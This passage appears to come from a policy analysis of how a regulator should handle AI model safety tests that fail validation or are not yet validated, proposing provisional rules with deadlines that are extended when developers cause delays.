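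A regulator should treat a test that fails validation differently from one that nobody has finished validating. If a good study shows that scores don't predict the criterion, the regulator should stop using the test. It must then treat all the models alike, and the right choice depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. With the previous section's figures, it would require safeguards for every model and ban none. If a missed danger were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the same reasoning would support holding back every model, and a legislature should make that decision, not a testing office.

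If the evidence is incomplete, a provisional rule with a deadline makes more sense. American hiring rules and banking guidance both allow the temporary use of a test or model before validation is complete, and drug regulators approve some medicines while a confirmatory trial continues. A provisional delay could weaken to a requirement for safeguards if the regulator missed its deadline. But developers hold much of the data needed for the validation study, so a rule that always weakened at the deadline would reward them for withholding it. The regulator should extend the deadline by the length of any delay a developer causes.
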